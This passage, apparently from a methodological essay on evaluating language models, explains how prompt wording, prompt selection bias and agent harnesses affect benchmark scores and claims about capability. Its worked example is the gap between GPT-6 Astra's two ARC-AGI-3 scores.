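E is the average over questions. Access@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that they all do. If five passengers ask the chatbot about dogs, Reliable@5 is the chance that all five get a right answer. Access@5 matters to one passenger who keeps rephrasing until the answer is right, but it helps her only if she can recognise a right answer.

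Two models with a mean accessibility of 0.5 can differ completely on these measures. One might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest, while the other solves every question half the time.

| | One attempt | Access@2 | Reliable@2 | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the questions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every question half the time | 50% | 75% | 25% | 97% | 3% |

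When only a handful of wordings have been tested, raising the success rate to the fifth power overestimates, on average, the chance that five wordings all succeed. For the question about dogs, this shortcut gives 0.75 to the fifth power, or 0.24. Faghih and colleagues instead count the possible sets of five wordings in which all five succeeded, which here is 6 of 56 sets, or 0.11.

### Models with the same average

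Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks. Most were open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the rest were OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-Mini. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, for example by reordering clauses or making the tone more casual. Software removed near-copies, and then other language models removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Human checkers agreed with this procedure on 97 to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Each remaining question had at least 5 wordings, and typically 7 to 10.

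| Median over models | Accuracy, original wording | Solved under every wording | Solved under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
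| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

On TruthfulQA, the typical model's result depended on the wording for more than half the questions. For about 15% of them, the original wording gave the opposite result from most other wordings, so analyzing single errors would often mislead.

Guessing can inflate the last column. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who guessed at random on each of seven wordings would answer 87% of questions correctly at least once, the same as the median model. Faulty rewordings can lower the middle column. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of pairs. If every disagreement involved a rewording that changed the question, and a typical question had six rewordings, about 13% of questions would have at least one faulty version. Every model received the same wordings, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the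 scores themselves.

Among 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by at most 2 points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 62 pairs, or 53%. (Faghih and colleagues left out SimpleQA, where every model failed most questions.)

Opposite rankings are expected when two models have nearly equal means, because Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean. If the means are exactly equal, the model that leads on one measure trails by the same amount on the other. Faghih and colleagues prove a similar result for any k. Each model has a curve showing the share of questions whose accessibility reaches each level from 0 to 1. If two models have equal means and their curves cross once, the model with more questions near 0 and 1 has the higher Reliable@k and the lower Access@k. The size of the gaps therefore matters more than the opposite rankings.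 Both gaps exceeded 2 points in 11 of the 118 pairs, and in 8 of those both were statistically significant.

For those few pairs, the choice of measure matters a lot. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly equal means, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5. On the questions each model could solve at all, Qwen3-1.7B needed an average of 1.92 attempts per success and GPT-5.4-Mini needed 1.50. Someone whose software can check each tool call might accept Qwen3-1.7B's extra attempts in order to solve more questions, but GPT-5.4-Mini would be better for someone who runs the calls unchecked.

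### Rewording compared with asking again

A model can also give different answers to the same wording. To separate this variation from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. They used three of the benchmarks, which made 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

In 11 of the 12 cases, two answers were more likely to be split, with one right and one wrong, when the wording differed than when it was the same. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of questions right.

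Spreading five attempts across five wordings, instead of repeating one wording, also raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. To see why, take the extreme case of a model that always succeeds on half the wordings of a question and always fails on the rest. Five attempts at one wording will all succeed or all fail, with a 50% chance of each. Five attempts at random wordings will include at least one success 97% of the time, but will all succeed only 3% of the time. Repeatedly sampling one prompt, the usual way to test whether a model can solve a problem in k attempts, would therefore underestimate what rephrasing can achieve and overestimate how consistent the model is across users.

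### The effects of reasoning and prompt optimisation

Changing a model or its prompt can affect accuracy and reliability by different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions. Faghih and colleagues turned on the built-in reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models. On five models, they also used GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that automatically search for better prompts.

| Average before → after | Accuracy | Solved under every wording | Solved under at least one |
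|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 89.6 → 92.9% | 70.5 → 78.3% | 96.4 → 97.4% |
| Reasoning, MMLU | 70.1 → 67.1% | 51.6 → 40.6% | 86.3 → 89.5% |
| Optimised prompt, TruthfulQA | 49.0 → 56.7% | 19.2 → 28.3% | 74.7 → 79.2% |
| Optimised prompt, GSM8K | 92.2 → 89.6% | 60.0 → 57.0% | 97.2 → 97.0% |

On GSM8K, the gain from reasoning was more than twice as large when the standard was success under every wording. On MMLU, reasoning made answers less consistent, and the reliable share fell by 11 points while accuracy fell by 3. Qwen3-8B gained 6.2 points of accuracy on MMLU but lost 4.4 points of reliable share. It's unclear why. The small rise in the last column isn't good evidence of new knowledge, because answers that vary more are more likely to include the right one of four options by luck.

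Some of the changes on single questions are noise. When Faghih and colleagues reran four set-ups on GSM8K without changing anything, estimated accessibility rose or fell for 5.5 to 11.6% of questions. Reasoning raised accessibility for 20% of GSM8K questions and lowered it for 7%, so many of the apparent losses could be noise.

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Optimised prompts lowered accuracy on GSM8K. One possible reason is that optimisation keeps the prompt that scored best on the examples it used, and the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

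Suppose the office tries 20 prompts on 200 messages, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 6 points, above 70%. An office that reports only its best score would therefore report 76% on average.

Using the same 200 messages for every prompt makes the bias smaller, because an easy set of messages raises all the scores together and favours none of them. If any two prompts differ in correctness on a share d of the n items, the average excess of the best of 20 is roughly

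1.87 × √( d / 2n )

If two prompts are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, they would differ on 42% of the messages, and the excess is the same 6 points. If they differ on only 10%, the excess is 3 points.

Some prompts may also really be better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for that case, in which noise accounts for the same share of the winner's apparent advantage as of the variation between scores. Suppose real differences and independent noise each have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The top scorer among 20 prompts would then average 78.6% on the test, but its true score would average 74.3%. The office would have found a better prompt, but only half of the prompt's apparent advantage would be real.

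Searches that accept one change at a time have a related problem. If an edit lowers true accuracy by 3 points and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the edit will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases it will seem to add 1.6 points on average.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias in real prompt searches. The study ran two kinds of search on 11 open models, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and type of search. But the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, with a setting that makes the weights nearly equal, so much of the gap could be a real advantage of the best prompt over an average one rather than bias.

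A better comparison comes from one of their methods, which picks the prompt on half the items, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten such splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's score on all the items. This gap slightly overstates the bias from choosing and scoring a prompt on the same items, because choosing with half the items sometimes leads to a worse prompt. So the bias was probably under a point here, but that can be enough to change a decision. In one mathematics comparison, the model GLM-4 scored 25.5% with its default prompt and 25.7% with the best prompt found. Choosing and testing the prompt on different items gave 24.8%, which is below the default, so the search no longer seemed worthwhile.

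A developer can produce this bias without intending to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Most published scores were above the same model's median across a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but notes that a developer may just have reported the prompt that worked best during development. A prompt can also work better for good reasons, so a score above the median doesn't by itself show that luck played a part.

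The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though the model isn't trained on the items, because the person choosing the prompt has used them to make that choice. With 500 messages, the office could compare its 20 prompts on 200 of them and test the best one once on the other 300. If it tries more prompts after seeing the result, it needs a new test set.

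Separate sets keep the reported score unbiased, but the office may still pick a poor prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed from one evaluation to the next, especially in small tests. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus an allowance for uncertainty. This favours a prompt with steady results over one that did slightly better on average but varied a lot.

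Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, searched for prompts that would extract information from patients' records both accurately and stably. A language model paraphrased each candidate prompt, and the researchers measured the flip rate, the proportion of answers that changed when the wording changed. The search gave equal weight to accuracy and stability. Compared with a search for accuracy alone, it lowered flip rates but sometimes modestly reduced accuracy. A low flip rate is useful only if the answers are also accurate, since a prompt that makes a model give the same wrong answer every time has a flip rate of zero.

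### Estimating the distribution cheaply

Testing 100 prompts on every question costs 100 times as much as a normal test. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce this with a method called PromptEval. Imagine a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each question. The tester fills in a small, balanced sample of the cells and estimates the rest with a model from educational testing,

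P(correct) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θ − β) )

where θ is the quality of the prompt and β the difficulty of the question. A prompt with θ = 1 would have a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. The method then averages each row, using real results where it has them and estimated probabilities elsewhere. More elaborate versions predict θ from the text of the prompt, so that similar prompts inform each other.

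The row averages show how accuracy varies over prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile (the level that only 5% of prompts exceed) as what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, they could estimate these quantiles over 100 prompts with about as much computation as two ordinary runs. Estimating the extreme quantiles took more data than estimating the median.

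PromptEval's formula assumes that a better prompt improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. It can't represent a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others, so it is better for estimating a prompt's average score than a question's accessibility.

With the full data for 15 open models, Maia Polo and colleagues also found that MMLU's overall average hides much of the variation between prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every prompt when they averaged scores over all 57 subjects, but within a single subject, most models had a gap of around 10 points between their best and worst prompts. The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge with 100 versions of its instructions, and 36% of the versions changed the ranking of four similar models.

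Estimating accessibility can also take little compute. Faghih and colleagues simulated a test that uses two wordings for each of half the questions, so it needs the same number of prompts as one ordinary run. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the estimates of mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were within 5 points of their full values at least 95% of the time for every model. The method worked less well on the smaller benchmarks. With three wordings for each of a third of the questions, the Reliable@3 estimate was that precise for only 30% of models on MMLU.

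How many prompts are enough depends on how much they differ. If the scores of different prompts have a standard deviation s, and the tester wants the average within a margin ε with 95% confidence, the number needed is about

N = ( 1.96 s / ε )²

With a standard deviation of 5 points, a margin of 2 points requires 24 prompts and a margin of 1 point requires 96. The tester doesn't know the standard deviation in advance and has to estimate it from a first batch. Lior and colleagues proposed a procedure of this kind in 2025. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) describes it as deriving the number of repeated runs by the method of moments, which uses estimated averages and variances. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) applies the same logic to repeated runs of a single prompt. It starts with 64 runs, calculates how many are needed and continues until the standard deviation stabilizes.

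The formula covers only the average over prompts. Studying the worst prompts requires a larger sample, since 59 random prompts are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%. Adding more prompts never makes up for a small set of questions.

### Choosing the population of prompts

Every measure in this section is an average or a proportion over some set of wordings, and no formula determines which wordings to include. Suppose the office's chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly when passengers write full sentences and 50% when they type a few keywords. If the tester weights the two styles equally, mean accessibility is 70%. If the tester weights them by use, and four passengers in five write full sentences, it is 82%.

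*SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for tasks that involve several documents, states its set of prompt options and samples from it at random. It varies features, such as prompt layout, that nobody has a principled reason to fix and that don't seem to make the task harder for a person. It also uses 20 paraphrases of each task's instructions, each equally likely to be selected. This makes the result reproducible, but equal weights are still a choice, and automatic paraphrases may not resemble what people write.

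Some paraphrasing methods preserve a prompt's meaning more reliably than others. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their paraphrases for the LMENTRY puzzles by hand, 96% of those from one method kept the original meaning, but only 79% of those from another did. A tester who skipped this check would mistake some effects of changed meaning for sensitivity to wording.

Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their wordings only approximate what real users write, and suggest weighting each one by how often people use it. The wordings are also all in English. The researchers included a wording only if they could score every model's answer to it, which excludes some of the formatting failures that users would encounter.

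The right population of prompts depends on who will write them. For its sorting program, the office writes one instruction and uses it for every message, so it needs to know how accurate that instruction is on new messages. The results of 99 instructions it will never use matter little. For its chatbot, passengers supply the wording, so the office should collect real questions, group those that ask the same thing and measure accessibility over them. The same model could do well at sorting messages and badly at answering passengers.

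### What developers disclose

Readers can judge a choice of prompts only if the developer describes it. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the techniques they used to get the model to perform (elicitation) in enough detail for outsiders to interpret the results. It also asks for the exact model version, representative statistics such as the mean and maximum, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative testing conditions. The checklist doesn't mention alternative wordings, but a developer could report them under the last item. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a weak test.

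In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, so they show what developers disclosed without being asked. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, and another 8 were only partly met. None of the reports met the remaining 7, which included full details of elicitation.

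Most individual tests did worse than this combined total. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. It was also the only company to leave out the human scores.

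The same virology test shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first pair of scores alone would have suggested that o3 was no better at the task.

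## What a prompt-dependent score says about capability

The transport office's model scored between 71% and 91%, depending on how much help it had. All of these scores are relevant to whether the model is able to sort the office's mail, but the office can't use them to answer that question until it decides what it means by "able".

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say on a given occasion, slips included. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate it so that it doesn't depend on a human idea of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational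 capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

A test score can overstate a student's competence if the student cheats, or understate it if the student panics. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often look for the equivalent of cheating in language models but seldom for the equivalent of panic. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence.

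BERT's results on tests of whether one sentence follows from another show that a model can score well without the ability being tested. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that three shortcuts explained much of its high score. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. BERT did much worse on sentences where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Auxiliary task demands can cause failure despite competence, but Millière and Rathkopf describe two other sources, one of which is a limit on computation. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester allows. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It preferred "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more, although the prompt and weights hadn't changed.

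The other source is interference inside the model. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network formed a general method for the sums while memorised answers still kept its score on new sums low. That score improved later in training, when the memorised answers faded.

### Can every failure be blamed on the prompt?

If a model can count as competent no matter how often it fails, the claim that it is competent may be impossible to disprove. Suppose the office's model fails with 100 prompts. Someone who believes in its ability can say that another prompt would have worked, and nobody can try every prompt. We learn very little about the model from a claim that no result could count against.

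Millière and Rathkopf don't discuss this objection, but their account does limit the acceptable excuses for a low score. Anyone who offers one has to name a factor that lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. A claim that the task also requires counting can be tested, but saying only that the prompt was bad doesn't identify any factor.

Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average people on puzzles about how a string of letters changes. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool that runs code. Giving the models such a tool would test this explanation, because their scores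 should recover if counting was the problem. People can still argue about whether keeping track of positions is separate from seeing the analogy.

Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. In a reply, Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, and the models then did as well as people or better.

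Researchers can also look inside the model, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. But a network can contain a mechanism that contributes little to its output, so finding a mechanism for addition in a model would not be enough to show that the model uses it.

Another reply is that a claim about competence should predict something. In *Just aware enough*, a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) treat abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", or tendencies to succeed in more than one kind of situation. They want evaluations to predict how a system will do on particular tasks. By this standard, anyone who says the office's model has a hidden ability to sort mail should be able to say under which conditions it will appear.

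Repeated failure also limits how common a working prompt can be. If one plausible prompt in 100 worked, a random sample of 299 would include at least one with 95% probability. After 299 clear failures, a rare working prompt may still exist, but few users would write it.

### Ability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a more exact definition. They start from a view that they think most people in machine learning hold without stating it, which is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. These include the prompt, the tools and the settings for choosing each word.

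Their objection to this view is that a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, borrowed from philosophers who analyse human abilities in terms of what a person would do if she tried. In simplified form, their definition is:

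> A model is able to do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the task's items when it tries.

To apply the definition, a tester must choose items that represent the task and a rule for success. She must also find at least one set of conditions under which the model succeeds, even if it fails under all the others. The model must succeed on many items, because a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce any given answer. Only attempts at the task count, so an output aimed at something else is not evidence for or against the capability.

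"Tries" means that doing the task is the best explanation of the output, not that the model wants anything. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test with two parts. Suppose the task is to add 23 and 34. If the tester changes the question in a way that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, the output should change. If she changes only the wording, such as to "the sum of 23 and 34", the output should stay the same. A model told to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but it fails the second part because its answer won't stay the same.

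In Harding and Sharadin's view, solved examples help partly by getting the model to try the intended task, which fits the Bayesian account of few-shot prompting. Asking a model to write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it tries.

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a refusal isn't a failed attempt, so it is no evidence that the model lacks the ability. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the released model refuses to write working attacks on software vulnerabilities. Without its production safeguards, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this skill. Harding and Sharadin admit that their definition has trouble with a model trained so well to refuse that no prompt could make it try. Most people would say that such a model had lost the ability. The definition can be amended to require that the model has some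 real probability of making the attempt.

In practice, the test for trying can also mistake a failed attempt for no attempt. Someone doing a multiplication that is too hard for her may get a different wrong answer each time, even though she is always trying. A model that does this fails the second part of the test, so the tester discards its answers.

Suppose the office words each of 100 messages in three ways. The model gives the right label every time for 60 messages and the same wrong label every time for 10. For the other 30, its label changes with the wording, and half of those answers are right. Its ordinary accuracy is 75%. If the office discards the 30 unstable messages as non-attempts, the model succeeds on 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%, but this score excludes the messages affected by rewording, which are the ones in dispute.

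Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They present the test as only one way to detect trying and warn that a result is less trustworthy when the tester has discarded many outputs. The office should at least report the 30% it threw out next to the 86%.

### Four hard cases

If only one prompt in a hundred succeeds, the success could be luck. If an office tries 100 prompts on ten messages each, and the program guesses blindly among three labels, there is a 29% chance that at least one prompt gets eight or more right. A program that is still guessing blindly would have only a 0.3% chance of doing that well with the winning prompt on ten new messages.

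If the prompt keeps working, whether the model has the ability depends on how capability is defined. Harding and Sharadin require success under only one set of conditions, so by their definition it does. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance over a distribution of prompts, which must stay above a baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. A model that needs one special prompt in 100 would not meet that definition, but the paper would call the ability latent because a prompt can bring it out without further training. The first definition suits the office's sorting program, and the second suits its chatbot.

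Suppose the prompt contains the method: "Check whether the message reports a fault. If it does, answer complaint." The model's labels now depend on the messages in the right way, so it is trying, and if it succeeds reliably, it has the ability to sort mail by a stated rule. It hasn't shown that it could discover the rule, but that hardly matters here because the rule is the office's own convention. It does matter for a mathematics problem if finding the method is most of the difficulty. Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't determine which ability a test is about, so the tester has to name it. "Can solve these problems when given the method" is a good claim if it is stated in full.

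**A prompt that nearly contains the answer.** Suppose the office adds a hint to each message, such as "this passenger is annoyed about a lift". To test whether the model also uses the message, the office can keep the hint and swap in the message about dogs. If the label stays "complaint", the model was following the hint. Harding and Sharadin rely on such checks to exclude prompts that a tester has rigged. Partial hints are harder to check, because a model can combine a hint with the message. The office can then remove the messages and score the model on the hints alone. If it scores 80% without the messages and 85% with them, reading the messages added little.

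When a model succeeds only after corrections, the meaning of its score depends on which messages were corrected. Corrections on old messages are part of the prompt, like solved examples, and success on new messages counts as usual. If the model was corrected on the message being scored, any claim about its ability must also mention who or what gave the feedback. For example, "can write this program when it can run the tests" describes a real use, because a programmer's software can run tests and return the errors, but the office has no such checker for its mail.

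### Whether help reveals an ability or supplies it

Of the questions that apply to all these cases, the most useful is whether the help carries over to new items. A prompt written before anyone has seen the test messages can't contain their labels, so if a one-sentence rule raises accuracy on hundreds of new messages, the model must be applying the rule itself. By contrast, The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of that 97.1% evidently came from what the harness's builders knew about the first game.

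It also matters whether the help is general or specific to an item. "Think before you answer" applies to any question, while a hint about the lift applies to only one. A list of strategies for one type of puzzle falls in between. The more specific the help, the more closely a tester should check how much of the solution it states. A simple way to measure this is to score answers based on the help alone.

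A much weaker model is another control. If a hint brings a tiny model up to the level of a large one, the hint probably accounts for most of the performance. If the hint doesn't help the tiny model, that is weaker evidence that the hint contributes little, because a weak model may be unable to process a long prompt. Equal gains can also occur without the hint giving away the answer, for example when the prompt fixes the format of both models' answers.

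*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, adds a test with false help. It measures success on a task in three conditions: without the results of earlier steps, with correct results supplied, and with false ones. In the office's case, the earlier step is to notice whether a message reports a fault:

| What the prompt says about the fault | Model P | Model Q |
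|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% |
| The truth | 95% | 95% |
| A falsehood | 20% | 66% |

The two invented models look the same when the tester's statements are true. When the statements are false, model P makes many more errors, which suggests that it copies the statement instead of using the message. Model Q relies mostly on the message and uses the statement when it fits the message. P may only be deferring to the tester, which users often want, but its 95% score is weak evidence that it can spot a fault.

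A small amount of further training can serve as a similar test. Harding and Sharadin think that a model that succeeds after a little fine-tuning probably had the ability already. They treat this as indirect evidence because the fine-tuned model is, strictly speaking, a different model.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based grid games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, so 50% doesn't mean that the player solved half the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, both on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

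The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes from turn to turn, but it has to select what goes in them. The Provider Adapter harness also retains the model's private reasoning between turns, and it compacts a conversation that grows too long, so the model can keep using its earlier work.

OpenAI had already described the effect of this difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At that time, the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model still saw its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

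ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low one. Reasoning effort mattered a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions needs more reasoning to reach them again. Oddly, the "none" setting beat "low" in the Standard harness. My guess is that a model without private reasoning puts more into its visible notes, which survive.

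OpenAI's announcement says Astra "saturates" the benchmark. In a footnote, OpenAI says the two settings better match real-world use and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize treats the harnesses as measuring different things: how models compare through the same interface, and how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim it is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

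By most of the tests above, the Provider Adapter revealed an ability. The two settings are the same for every game and contain no information about any game's rules, and they worked on unpublished games. The harness preserves the model's own earlier work, although ARC Prize can't inspect that work directly because the reasoning is private.

OpenAI also switched on the same two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's weaker predecessor, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the settings supplied the solutions, Sol should have scored much closer to 100%. The two models played different sets of games, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the public set was probably no harder for Sol, since its official score was only 7.8%.

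OpenAI's results table also puts Sol's 7.8% next to Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% under the official conditions, but TNW reports that it cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents, which develops harness software, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own product. If these results hold up, a near-perfect score no longer separates Astra from a model that did half as well in the Standard harness. We would then need to know how much each harness contributed, and running a much weaker model in the same harness would be a good way to find out.

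OpenAI and ARC Prize mainly disagree about whether choosing what to write down is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize says the benchmark tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Note-taking isn't on this list, which is a reason to treat it as an auxiliary demand, although deciding which facts about a game matter is arguably part of modelling it. The people who set the human baseline had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect.

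The 99.9% is clearly a score for a language model plus its harness, a combination that *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as an agentic model. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that every evaluation keeps it fixed. Retained reasoning doesn't meet that standard, because ARC Prize now reports results with and without it. But any developer can switch it on through OpenAI's documented interface, so customers can also use the combination.

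The result shows that Astra can solve unfamiliar games of this kind very efficiently when it keeps its earlier reasoning, but much less efficiently when it has to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the result doesn't extend to open-ended problems.

### Can, usually does, dependably does, cannot

People often use "the model can do this" for several claims that need different evidence:

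| Claim about a model | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It can | It succeeds reliably under some stated conditions | A high score on new items under those conditions, with checks for guessing and for answers in the prompt |
| It usually does | It succeeds more often than not in ordinary use | An average over a random sample of the prompts it will meet |
| It dependably does | It fails less often than a stated limit | A large sample of such prompts with very few failures |
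| It cannot | It fails under all reasonable conditions | Failure despite a serious search over prompts, examples, tools and attempts |

One good prompt is enough to support the claim that a model can do a task, but it is weak evidence that the model usually does. Showing that the model does the task dependably requires far more testing. If an office's chatbot answers 299 randomly chosen questions without an error, the office can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails less than 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 questions without an error.

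*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws similar lines using a model's probability of success on a task. It sets one threshold close to zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one above which success is reliable. Between them, a model sometimes succeeds but often fails. The higher threshold depends on the use, since some errors could be acceptable from a shop assistant's chatbot but not from a hospital's. For harmful abilities, Harding and Sharadin note that success in a single situation may be enough to cause concern.

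The lower threshold is hard to establish by testing. After 299 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 successes in a million requests. The failures also only cover the conditions tested. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a lack of capability from one failed item, since the cause could be unclear wording or a mistake in reading the answer. It instead looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar items. This filters out one-off errors, but a harness that handicaps the model on every item will also produce a stable pattern.

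The claim that a model cannot do a task is more convincing when there is a theoretical reason for the failure. Millière and Rathkopf cite proofs that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems when they have to answer at once. The limit is less strict when the model can write out intermediate steps, so even a claim backed by these proofs has to state the conditions.

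One of the public ARC-AGI-3 games shows how easily a claim that a model cannot do a task can be wrong. In July 2026, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level of the game beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when run with retained reasoning and compaction.
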